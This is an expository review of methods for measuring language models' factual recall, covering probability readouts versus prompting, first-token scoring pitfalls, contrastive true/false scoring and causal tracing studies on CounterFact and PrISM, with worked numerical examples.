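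### The case for reading probabilities directly

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found nearly the opposite pattern. For example, they compared the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with the probabilities of the same two words after a prompt that quoted the phrase and included a question about what should come next. A model can fail the prompted version even if it has learned the grammar, because it must also report what it has learned.

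Hu and Levy (2023) tested three Flan-T5 models and three from the GPT-3 family on predicting words, judging grammar and choosing plausible endings ("The archer released the arrow", not "the interview"). Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking for the answer in a prompt. The less a prompted task resembled predicting the next word, the less its results agreed with the direct ones.

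Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure when prompted doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). Their results don't contradict the newer results, because they come from older models and mostly concern language rather than facts. Their prompts also asked about sentences, while Bondielli and colleagues asked the factual question itself. But the same caution now applies to ranking, since a large model's failure to rank statements correctly doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

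Instruction tuning can also make recall worse. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) asked models for the areas of 100 lakes and other places, without giving options. They sampled each model 8 to 12 times per place and counted its most frequent answer as right if it was within 5% of the true area. The base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88% right by completing statements. The instruction-tuned version got 59% right in its chat format and 58% with the same unfinished statements, so the chat format can't have caused the drop.

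The base model gave the correct area in at least one sample for 95% of places, and the tuned model did so for 69%. Khalil and Mourad infer that tuning made the model forget facts. Tuning may instead have concentrated the probability on fewer answers, in which case a correct answer could keep a probability of a few percent and still be missing from a dozen samples. Reading the probabilities would help distinguish these explanations. The loss also varies by model, and was only 8 points for both Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo.

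### When the first token isn't the answer

A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the response. With a chat model, this can give a different answer from the one the model writes, because the response may begin with "Sure" or a refusal. The 2025 paper *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* also describes responses such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token matches option A although the model's answer is C.

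Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token choice differed from the written answer in six instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, the two differed on between 9.0% (Mixtral 8x7B) and 51.4% (Llama-2 7B) of questions. Llama-2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. For one version of Mistral 7B, the two methods disagreed on 15.1% of questions even though their accuracies were almost the same (52.0% and 51.2%). Methods with similar average accuracy can therefore disagree on many individual questions, which matters when selecting facts that a model knows.

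Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined P(True), a method that shows a model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of "True" as the model's confidence. The default prompt in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty, offers the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False". On 500 TriviaQA questions, three Qwen3 models nearly always began their answers with "(A" or "(B". The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 0.00000005, and the resulting scores separated right answers from wrong ones worse than chance.

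Guo and colleagues fixed this by starting the response for the model and comparing the two labels, which raised the average AUROC to 0.868. Simply dividing the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False" worked almost as well (0.860), so even these tiny probabilities were informative.

Renormalizing over the permitted answers does not always produce a useful score. In one experiment, the models saw a quoted multiple-choice question and had to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. They usually began by answering the question themselves. Renormalizing over the permitted forecasts left the average AUROC at 0.493, no better than chance, while starting the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 0.615. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers. A low total suggests that the model is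 about to write something else, but only a comparison with known answers shows whether the score is still useful.

To test a chat model's factual recall, one can start the assistant's response with "The Space Needle is in downtown" and read the probabilities of the next token. Saving the written answer also helps. *TCMQA* (2026), a set of questions about traditional Chinese medicine, records both the written answer and the most probable letter from one run, so an answer in the wrong format isn't mistaken for a failure of recall when the model favors the right letter.

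### Comparing "true" with "false"

If wording distorts the likelihood of a statement, one remedy is to score the same statement twice and subtract. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, put a claim $y$ after a phrase such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same phrase with "false". If $z_1$ and $z_0$ are the two phrases and $L$ is the number of tokens in the claim, the evidence and the resulting confidence are

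$$E(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid z_1) - \log p(y \mid z_0)}{L}, \qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E(y) + \alpha)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the logarithm of the odds that a claim is true before scoring, which is 0 if half of the claims are true. They average $E$ over five pairs of phrases. In this invented example, each claim has eight tokens:

| Claim | Log-probability after "true" | Log-probability after "false" | Evidence | Confidence |
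|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, ordinary wording | −20.0 | −22.4 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Seattle, awkward wording | −32.0 | −34.4 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Portland, ordinary wording | −23.0 | −22.2 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

Likelihood alone ranks the false claim about Portland above the true but awkwardly worded one about Seattle. The subtraction cancels the awkward wording's effect on likelihood, at least when that effect is the same after both phrases.

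Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages, using base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.689, compared with 0.644 for perplexity and 0.694 for P(True) normalized against "False". In English, the method had the highest AUROC, at 0.778, compared with 0.724 for perplexity and 0.744 for normalized P(True). These results give the wording explanation some support, but the gain over perplexity is modest and the test compares separate claims instead of the options for one question.

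The method also had the lowest average calibration error, 0.115, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the share of claims that turn out to be true. But a method that gave every claim a confidence of 50% would have no calibration error on a balanced dataset, and dividing by length pushes the scores toward 50%. Without the division, the first claim in the table would get 0.92 instead of 0.57. In Hindi and Thai, where the calibration error was lowest, the AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.60. The confidence also depends on knowing how many claims are true. When Srey and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0 but made the mix of true and false claims very uneven, the error rose to about 0.4.

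The contrast worked better on base models (0.736) than on instruction-tuned models in their chat format (0.652). Normalized P(True) fell further, from 0.782 to 0.550. The P(True) prompt used the same "(A) True" and "(B) False" labels that caused problems in lm-polygraph, so part of that drop may come from reading the wrong tokens.

### Models that return few or no probabilities

All these comparisons need access to token probabilities, which companies often restrict. Hu and Levy report that in 2023 OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's interface returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens at each position for GPT-4o. Since access varies between models and over time, a study should state the exact model and the date.

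A list of the top 20 tokens shows the target's probability and rank if the target is among them. Otherwise, its rank is at least 21 and its probability is no higher than that of the 20th token. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.0004, for example, the target's surprisal is at least 7.8 nats. It's better to report that limit than to treat the target as impossible, which would make the mean log-probability minus infinity. A list of likely next tokens isn't enough to compute the perplexity of a statement, which requires the probability of every token in the text the researcher supplies.

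If the interface returns only text, the researcher can estimate an answer's probability by sampling repeatedly and counting. If 30 of 100 answers are "Seattle", its probability is likely to be between about 21% and 39%. If none are, it could still be as high as 3%, so distinguishing a probability of 0.1% from 0.01% would take thousands of samples. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, points out that sampling also does not separate the model's distribution from the effect of the decoding settings. Some settings exclude improbable tokens completely, so no number of samples would reveal them.

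Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge claims written by a Llama model, taking either the confidence it stated between 0 and 1 or the probabilities it gave to the tokens "true" and "false". The two scores were similarly useful for filtering out false claims. A stated confidence can therefore replace token probabilities for some purposes, but it doesn't give the rank or probability of a particular answer.

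### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons before answering, its first token begins the reasoning, so that token's probability is a poor guide to the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows this with school math problems. The instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995, but its accuracy barely changed when the researchers forced it to start with a much less probable one.

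The probability of the answer token after the reasoning is also misleading, since a model that has just written "so it must be Seattle" will make "Seattle" almost certain. A better measure averages over many samples of reasoning. If $c$ is the prompt, $a$ the answer and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ the sampled reasoning texts, then

$$p(a \mid c) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a \mid c, z_i)$$

If "Seattle" has probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.01 after three reasoning texts, the estimate is their mean, 0.66. Most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so counting correct answers gives nearly the same result, and not having access to the probabilities matters less here.

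Neither figure shows whether the model could have recalled the fact in one step, since the reasoning may have helped the model recall it or ruled out the alternatives. To measure one-step recall, the researcher has to turn off the reasoning, as Guo and colleagues did with Qwen3, and read the next token after an unfinished answer.

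## Why causal tracing starts from facts the model completes correctly

Causal tracing is a method for finding which of a model's internal states carry the information it uses to recall a fact. It also starts by reading the model's prediction for the next token after an unfinished statement. Meng and colleagues, who developed the method for factual recall, then damage the network's representation of the subject's name so that the target probability falls. They repair one internal state at a time and measure how much of the probability returns. If the target probability was almost zero to begin with, the damage can barely lower it, and the repairs have little to restore.

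GPT-2 XL, the main model in their study, turns each token into a vector and revises that vector in 48 successive layers. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a$ is the output of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. The model computes its logits from the final hidden state of the last token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "The Space Needle is in downtown" into seven tokens, because "Needle" becomes " Need" and "le", so this prompt has 48 × 7 = 336 hidden states to test.

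### Three runs of the model

1. In the clean run, the model processes the ordinary prompt. The researcher records the target probability and saves every hidden state.
2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random numbers to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens and leaves the other tokens alone. The model can still read "is in downtown" but no longer gets a usable name, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
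3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces one hidden state with its value from the clean run. The rest of the network computes as usual, and the researcher reads the target probability again.

The third run is repeated for every hidden state, which produces a map of tokens and layers. Let $P(t)$ be the target probability in the clean run, $P_*(t)$ the probability in the noised run, and $P_{*,i,l}(t)$ the probability after restoring the state of token $i$ at layer $l$. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are

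$$\text{TE} = P(t) - P_*(t), \qquad \text{IE}_{i,l} = P_{*,i,l}(t) - P_*(t)$$

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced "The Space Needle is in the city of" in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring a state then raised the probability to 0.500 (an invented figure), its indirect effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the total effect.

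Indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. The states of one token at layers 15 and 16 contain much of the same information, so restoring either one can bring back the same part of the lost probability. Restoring the last token's final-layer state always brings back all the lost probability, because the model computes the logits from that state alone. An indirect effect can be negative if restoring the state makes the target even less probable.

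The noised run serves much the same purpose as a prompt without a subject. Any probability the model still assigns to "Seattle" comes mostly from the template, along with whatever part of the name survives the noise. The total effect therefore resembles the gain $G$ from the earlier section on learned facts, except that it is a difference in probabilities rather than log probabilities.

### Why a weak prediction leaves little to trace

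Because a probability can't be negative,

$$\text{TE} = P(t) - P_*(t) \le P(t)$$

Noise can lower the target's probability by at most its starting value, so the total effect can be as large as 0.90 for a target with a probability of 0.90, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01. Rank also limits the total effect. A target ranked 50th has a probability of at most 1/50, so its total effect can't exceed 0.02.

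Small effects are hard to measure because the result depends on the random noise the researcher adds, so Meng and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten samples of noise. If the remaining random error in the probability is about 0.005, it hardly matters for a total effect of 0.80, but it is larger than a total effect of 0.004.

But a high clean probability doesn't guarantee a large total effect. A model that completes most prompts about continents with "Antarctica" may do so almost as confidently when noise hides the subject. The noise also has to be strong enough. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. When they reduced it to one standard deviation, the average total effect became very small, and the indirect effects were hard to see.

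In one of their traces, the prompt was about a musician whose instrument was the piano, and GPT-2 XL had low confidence in the answer. Restoring feed-forward outputs within the musician's name had no decisive effect at any layer. The model seemed to guess the piano from the word "performing" in the prompt, so there was little recall of the musician to locate.

### The 1,000 known facts

In studies like these, a fact counts as known if the model under study passes a stated completion test for it. Meng and colleagues used the capitalized-word test described earlier and drew 1,000 prompts at random from those that passed.

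The average total effect can be at most 27.0%, the target's mean probability on these prompts. Noise lowered that mean to 8.47%, just under a third of its original value. The paper reports an average total effect of 18.6%, which matches the difference between these two figures up to rounding.

Moving the words before the object into the prompt may also make some total effects smaller. If a model continued "Jimi Hendrix plays the" with "electric guitar", the word "electric" would become part of the prompt. The noise affects only the name, so "electric" would still make "guitar" more likely in the noised run.

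The main results for the subject's last token are:

| What the researchers restored | Average indirect effect | Divided by the average total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, at layer 15 | 8.7% | 47% |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 6.6% | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | 1.6% | 9% |

The second and third rows use ten layers because restoring a single feed-forward or attention output had a negligible effect. The last two percentages nearly add up to the first only by coincidence, because the experiments restored different numbers of layers and their effects can overlap.

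The 8.7% indirect effect doesn't match the paper's supplement, which gives 15.0% as the mean target probability after restoring the state at layer 15. Subtracting 8.47% leaves 6.5%. The first version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, has the same 15.0% in its appendix but no average indirect effects in its main text. The later version added the 8.7%.

Both versions also give 15.0% for the feed-forward outputs, where it does fit the reported effect of 6.6%. The figure for the single state may therefore be a copying error or left over from an earlier experiment. Depending on which number is right, restoring one state brought back about 35% or 47% of the total effect, a large share for one of several hundred states.

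These averages also hide differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer separately for each fact, restoring one state at the subject's last token raised the mean target probability to 19.5%. The best layer evidently varies from fact to fact, although choosing it after seeing the results also favors layers that did well by chance.

Across the whole map, the strongest effects were in the late layers at the prompt's last token and in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token. The late effect is expected because the model produces its answer at the prompt's last token. Attention mattered much more there than at the subject, and restoring ten layers of it raised the mean probability to 16.5%.

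Meng and colleagues restored the hidden states at the subject's last token again, this time keeping the feed-forward outputs there at their noised values. Restoring a low layer now had much less effect, but restoring a higher layer had nearly as much as before. They concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers look up stored facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

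### CounterFact and two very different baselines

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing facts in a model. It has 21,919 records, with 20,391 subjects but only 749 objects. Each record pairs a true triple from ParaRel, the set of paraphrased templates by Elazar and colleagues, with a false object for the same relation. For the Eiffel Tower, the true object is Paris and the false one could be Rome.

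A record also contains a main prompt, two paraphrases, and ten prompts about other subjects, such as the Louvre, that share the true object. An editing method succeeds if it makes the model favor Rome for the Eiffel Tower in all the paraphrases and still favor Paris for the Louvre. Studies of recall that don't edit the model can use the false object as a comparison for the true one.

Published figures give two very different impressions of how well GPT-J knows these facts before any edit:

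| Test | Records | GPT-J passes |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy continuation names the true object within 36 tokens | 2,000 | 32.6% |
| The true object is more probable than the foil | 2,000 | 83.7% |

The first figure comes from Hase and colleagues, who kept 652 facts for a comparison of tracing with editing. They started with the first 2,000 records, according to a copy of their code's notes on Ecosyste.ms (*belief-localization*), so they kept 32.6%. The second figure follows from a table by Meng and colleagues, in which the unedited GPT-J gave the false object the higher probability in 16.3% of cases. GPT-2 XL did so in 22.2% of 7,500 records, so it gave the true object the higher probability in about 78%.

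Both figures for GPT-J are right, but the second test is far easier because choosing between two objects at random would score 50%. If GPT-J recognized the true object for a share $k$ of the facts and guessed on the rest, its score would be $k + (1-k)/2$, which equals 83.7% when $k$ is about 67%. This share is still twice the completion rate, so lucky guesses explain only part of the gap.

Much of the rest probably comes from false objects that are easy to rule out. Meng and colleagues chose false objects to which the model gave low probability, so that inserting them would be hard. One prompt in Hase and colleagues' paper is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", with Spain as the true object and Sweden as the false one. A model can get this comparison right by associating Madrid with Spain. To pass the completion test, it has to write "Spain", so a sentence about the university's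 campus in Madrid would fail.

On average, the true object's probability was only 7.2 percentage points higher than the false one's in GPT-J, and 4.8 points higher in GPT-2 XL. In many of the cases where the model preferred the true object, both tokens must therefore have been improbable. A model that gives Spain a probability of 0.004 and Sweden 0.001 passes the comparison, but its total effect for Spain can't exceed 0.004. So the 84% is a poor guide to how many facts a researcher could trace using the target probability.

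Some facts pass even the completion test but leave very little to trace. For an experiment on erasing facts, Hase and colleagues required a target probability of at least 0.02 at the end of the prompt, and only 489 of the 652 facts that GPT-J had "completed correctly" met this condition. A fact can pass the test despite a lower probability because the object may appear anywhere in the 36-token completion, while tracing measures only the probability of the first token. Meng and colleagues' way of building prompts avoids this problem.

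### Averaging over facts

Suppose noise lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.10 for Fact A and from 0.05 to 0.01 for Fact B. Both facts lose most of their probability, but the total effect is 0.80 for Fact A and 0.04 for Fact B, a 20-fold difference.

The researcher then restores one state at the subject's last token and, in a separate run, one at the prompt's last token. Restoring the subject state raises Fact A to 0.30 and Fact B to 0.04. Restoring the prompt state raises Fact A to 0.50 and Fact B to 0.015. (All these numbers are invented.)

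| | Total effect | Indirect effect, subject state | Indirect effect, prompt state | Share regained, subject state | Share regained, prompt state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% | 50% |
| Fact B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 75% | 12.5% |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.115 | 0.203 | 50% | 31% |

The prompt state is nearly twice as important as the subject state when measured by the mean indirect effect. Dividing each indirect effect by that fact's total effect before averaging makes the subject state more important, because Fact B then counts as much as Fact A.

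It matters whether the researcher divides before or after averaging. Dividing the mean indirect effect by the mean total effect gives 27% for the subject state and 48% for the prompt state, so the prompt state comes out ahead again. The reason is that the ratio of the means is itself a weighted average of the facts' shares:

$$\frac{\sum_f \text{IE}_f}{\sum_f \text{TE}_f} = \sum_f w_f \frac{\text{IE}_f}{\text{TE}_f}, \qquad w_f = \frac{\text{TE}_f}{\sum_g \text{TE}_g}$$

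Fact A has a weight of 95% in this example. The GPT-2 XL percentages in the earlier table are ratios of means, so they too mostly reflect the facts with the largest total effects.

Hase and colleagues divided each fact's recovered probability by its total effect before averaging, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. This weights facts equally but greatly magnifies errors on weakly predicted facts. An error of 0.01 in the restored probability changes Fact A's share by about 1 percentage point and Fact B's by 25. If the total effect is close to zero, the share can take almost any value, and its sign flips if noise raises the target probability. Normalizing therefore makes it more important to leave out facts with tiny total effects. A researcher could also report both averages, since a large difference would show that strongly and weakly predicted facts behave differently.

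### Probability or logit difference

Changing the score that the tracing uses can also remove the ceiling. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three scores: the target probability, the logit difference between the target and a foil, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution is from the one in the clean run. ("Activation patching" is a broader name for methods that copy internal states between runs.) They recommend the logit difference, normalized in the same way as above:

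$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}}$$

Suppose a model gives the target a probability of 0.004 and the foil 0.0001, and noise makes the two probabilities equal. The total effect on the target's probability can't exceed 0.004, but the logit difference falls from 3.7 to 0. A researcher could easily trace that change, even though the model would almost never write the target.

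Zhang and Nanda favor the logit difference partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.01 in the noised run. Restoring a component that raises the target's logit by 2 brings the probability to 0.069, while restoring one that lowers it by 2 brings the probability to 0.001. Both change the logit difference by the same amount, but the first changes the probability about seven times as much.

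Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention components that lower the correct name's score. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping one name for the other, they detected both components using the logit difference but only one using probability. When they corrupted the prompts with noise, they detected both components with either measure. The arithmetic behind the argument is sound, but one missed component on one task doesn't show how often probability causes such errors in factual recall.

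With the logit difference, researchers can include facts that the model doesn't complete correctly. Zhang and Nanda selected 145 pairs of prompts from Meng and colleagues' data for their factual dataset, and GPT-2 XL's accuracy on them is only 49.0%. But the tracing then explains only why the model prefers the target to one foil, which may be an easy choice, as with Virginia and Milan. The divergence needs no target, but if the model completes the prompt wrongly, a state that restores the clean distribution restores the wrong answer.

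For factual recall, the choice of corruption seems to matter at least as much as the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda paired similar prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, so they could replace the subject instead of adding noise. When they added noise, restoring the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers at the subject's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. The peak was much weaker when they replaced the subject, whichever score they used. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high across different numbers of restored layers.

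Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's normal operation by giving it inputs unlike those in its training. They prefer to replace the subject with another, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic problems replacement gave the sharper peak. Replacing the subject also changes what the total effect measures. Rome correctly completes "The Colosseum is in", so the total effect compares the original fact with a competing fact instead of a missing name.

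### Filters in a study of mixture-of-experts models

Lu and colleagues used the logit difference in their study of mixture-of-experts models. The base version of Qwen3 that they tested has 128 experts (feed-forward subnetworks) in each layer and uses 8 for each token. Their other model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 8 per layer and uses 2. They went through CounterFact in random order and kept a fact only if it met three conditions:

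- The true object and the foil are both single tokens for the model.
- In the clean run, the true object's logit is at least 1.0 higher than the foil's.
- Noise reduces this difference by at least 0.5.

The second condition ensures that there is a preference to trace, and the third ensures that the noise disturbs it. Neither requires a correct completion. A logit difference of at least 1.0 means only that the true object is at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil, so a fact would qualify with probabilities of 0.003 for the true object and 0.001 for the foil. By this standard, finding 256 usable facts took 390 records for Qwen3 (66% usable) and 581 for Mixtral (44%).

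The third condition screens out predictions that barely depend on the subject, which a completion test can't detect. But Lu and colleagues used the same single sample of noise for each fact to apply this condition and to run the experiment. The filter therefore favors facts for which that sample did unusually large damage, and a fresh sample would probably do less on average. They also tried looser thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25 with twice as many facts, and the main pattern held. Only 15 of the 256 facts in the new test set were also in the strict one, so the result is unlikely to depend on a few unusual facts.

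They used half of the facts to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to test the choice. In Qwen3, restoring the whole feed-forward output of layer 44 at the prompt's last token raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average. Restoring only the chosen expert raised it by 0.463, about half as much, but 0.400 more than restoring other active experts in the same layer. When they inserted that expert's contribution from a different fact, the logit difference fell by 0.032, so the expert's contribution was specific to the fact.

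The result was different in Mixtral. Restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the chosen expert contributed only 0.099, less than the other active experts did. The two experts the model had selected in the clean run worked better together than random pairs from the same layer. A successful restoration of a whole layer therefore doesn't show that a single expert is responsible. Lu and colleagues also changed only the last token of the prompt, so they didn't test the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues found their early effects.

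The filters kept a different set of facts for each model, which makes the two models harder to compare. For example, Mixtral's set has 26 facts about people's native languages and Qwen3's has 16. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the models as separate case studies. The mix of relations could matter a great deal, since restoring the Qwen3 expert raised the logit difference by 1.387 on five facts about where people worked but by only 0.018 on seven facts about genre.

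## How the choice of facts changes where they seem to be stored

Causal tracing can show where a model recalls a fact only if the model does recall it, and a correct completion doesn't guarantee recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) therefore checked the known facts that Meng and colleagues had released, which are 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

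They looked for two warning signs. One was a cue that could give the answer away. They flagged a fact if its answer was among GPT-2 XL's top ten predictions for the same template with a word like "He" or "It" as the subject, or for a prompt asking where the person's name is common. This flagged 510 facts, 335 because of the template, 155 because of the name and 20 because of both. The other sign was a subject that few people had looked up on Wikipedia in 2019, which GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorized much about. There were 365 of these, and many also had a cue:

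| | Obscure subject | Better-known subject |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cue | 172 | 338 |
| No cue found | 193 | 478 |

Only 478 facts, about 40% of the set, passed both checks. (Another 28 are missing from the popularity counts.)

GPT-2 XL may still have learned some of the rest, since filters for cues also flag facts that a model has learned. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient when the answer is a country. The name check was suitable for only 205 of the facts, and it flagged most of them. On the other hand, some of the 478 may be lucky guesses. The set has only one prompt per fact, so Saynova and colleagues couldn't test whether the answers stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

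Other problems come from moving GPT-2 XL's own words into the prompt. One prompt ends with "plays the sport of ice", which gives away "hockey". Eight prompts contain "not", such as "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", for which the set's correct answer is "French".

Adding noise to the subject raised the target probability for 22 facts, making the total effect negative, and lowered it by less than 40% for another 37. Saynova and colleagues found a possible template cue in 18 of the 22, including the pattern "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

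### Four kinds of completion

To study recall separately from guessing, Saynova and colleagues built new datasets, called PrISM, for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Each model needs its own dataset because models differ in what they have learned. Three criteria determine the class of a completion:

1. Fact completion: the prompt gives a subject and a relation, and the prediction is the right type of answer, such as a place for a birthplace.
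2. Confidence: the same answer is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
3. No reliance on cues: the filters find no cue, and the subject is well known enough for the model to have memorized the fact.

These give four classes, shown here with the numbers for GPT-2 XL:

| Class | Where the examples come from | Example | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences, cut off before a word that is neither capitalized nor a number | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 1,000 |
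| Guess | Obscure subjects, with an answer that reaches the top three for only one paraphrase | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 3,282 |
| Cue-based answer | Invented subjects, with a confident answer that matches one type of cue | "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" → "Canada" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Better-known subjects, with a confident and correct answer and no cue | "Palermo is the capital of" → "Sicily" | 1,322 |

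In these datasets, "confidence" means that the model answers consistently across different wordings, and a confident answer can have a low probability. Only the examples of exact recall require a correct answer. Tracing on these datasets therefore measures the probability of the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct.

Invented subjects are a good source of cue-based answers, since the model can't have memorized anything about them. Exact recall is harder to confirm, because that class depends on the filters catching every cue. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers in which the filters found no cue, even though the subjects were invented. For example, it associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. The same filters could miss similar cues in the names of real people.

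Two of the published examples of exact recall look doubtful because the subject's name hints at the answer. GPT-2 XL completed "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore", where Ong is a common surname. It also completed "Shibuya-kei, that was created in" with "Japan". Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, but the name filter works only for people. Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cases, and they require the subject to be popular partly to compensate.

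### Tracing each class separately

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 completions from each class. Like Hase and colleagues, they divided each indirect effect by the total effect before averaging, but they also limited the result to between −1 and 1.

Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues had located factual recall. For guesses and ordinary text, the late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most, a peak that was much smaller for exact recall. No single position was decisive for cue-based answers, although the subject's last token mattered somewhat more than it did for ordinary text. The results for the two Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

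They then traced a mixture of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 cue-based answers and 330 guesses. The average again peaked in the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, even though two thirds of the completions came from classes without a clear peak there.

For example, suppose restoring those layers regains 60% of the lost probability for exact recall and 10% for the other two classes, while restoring any other position regains 10% for every class. The mixture then averages 26.5% at the subject's last token and 10% everywhere else. The average peaks clearly at that token, although only the exact-recall facts, a third of the mixture, have such a peak. The real mixture had an even stronger peak without division by the total effect, because exact recall dominated the average.

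This doesn't prove that Meng and colleagues' peak came from such a mixture, and Saynova and colleagues don't claim it did. Their results support the original idea that the middle feed-forward layers help recall facts, since the peak is clearest where recall is most likely. But an average peak can't show that a model recalled most of the facts in the set.

The classes also differed when the researchers stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject's tokens in nine neighbouring layers and measured how far the prediction's probability fell. For GPT-2 XL, the largest fall was about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for ordinary text. Saynova and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Geva and colleagues found a fall of 60% on CounterFact facts. That is halfway between their figures for guesses and exact recall, as one would expect if CounterFact contains both.

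Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by about 50% for guesses and ordinary text, but by only 15% to 45% for exact recall. For cue-based answers, blocking attention to the subject made little difference on average, because it slightly lowered the probability when the cue was the person's name and raised it when the cue was the template.

Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the class of a completion from its tracing results. It was right 73% of the time for GPT-2 XL, compared with 25% by chance. It correctly labeled 227 of 250 examples of ordinary text, but it mislabeled 52 of 250 cases of exact recall as cue-based answers. The classes also differ in other ways, such as whether the subject is real, so the classifier may have used those differences as well as how the model reached its answer.

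### Separating class from confidence

The PrISM results also depend on how probable the prediction is. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability completions from the same classes, the last token's state had larger effects than for high-probability ones. They suggest that their confidence test may need improvement, or that models process high- and low-probability predictions differently.

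Exact recall generally comes with higher probabilities than guessing. Suppose that the peak at the subject's last token is 50% for high-probability predictions and 10% for low-probability ones, whatever their class. If 80% of the exact-recall completions and 20% of the guesses have high probabilities, the average peak will be 42% for exact recall and 18% for guesses, even though class itself has no effect on the peak.

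The main results use the most probable completions from each class, but this selection is stricter for some classes than for others. For GPT-2 XL, the top 1,000 completions in each class are the top 76% of exact recall, the top 30% of guesses and the top 12% of cue-based answers.

A matched comparison would group the completions by their probability in the clean run and compare the classes within each group. This requires enough high-probability guesses and low-probability recalled facts for the classes to overlap. The total effects should be similar too, since noise might cut one prediction from 0.50 to 0.01 and another only to 0.40. Ideally, the relations, templates and lengths of the subjects' names would also match. The 1,322 cases of exact recall come from only 191 facts, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty from the number of facts, not prompts.

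### Matching by probability in masked diffusion models

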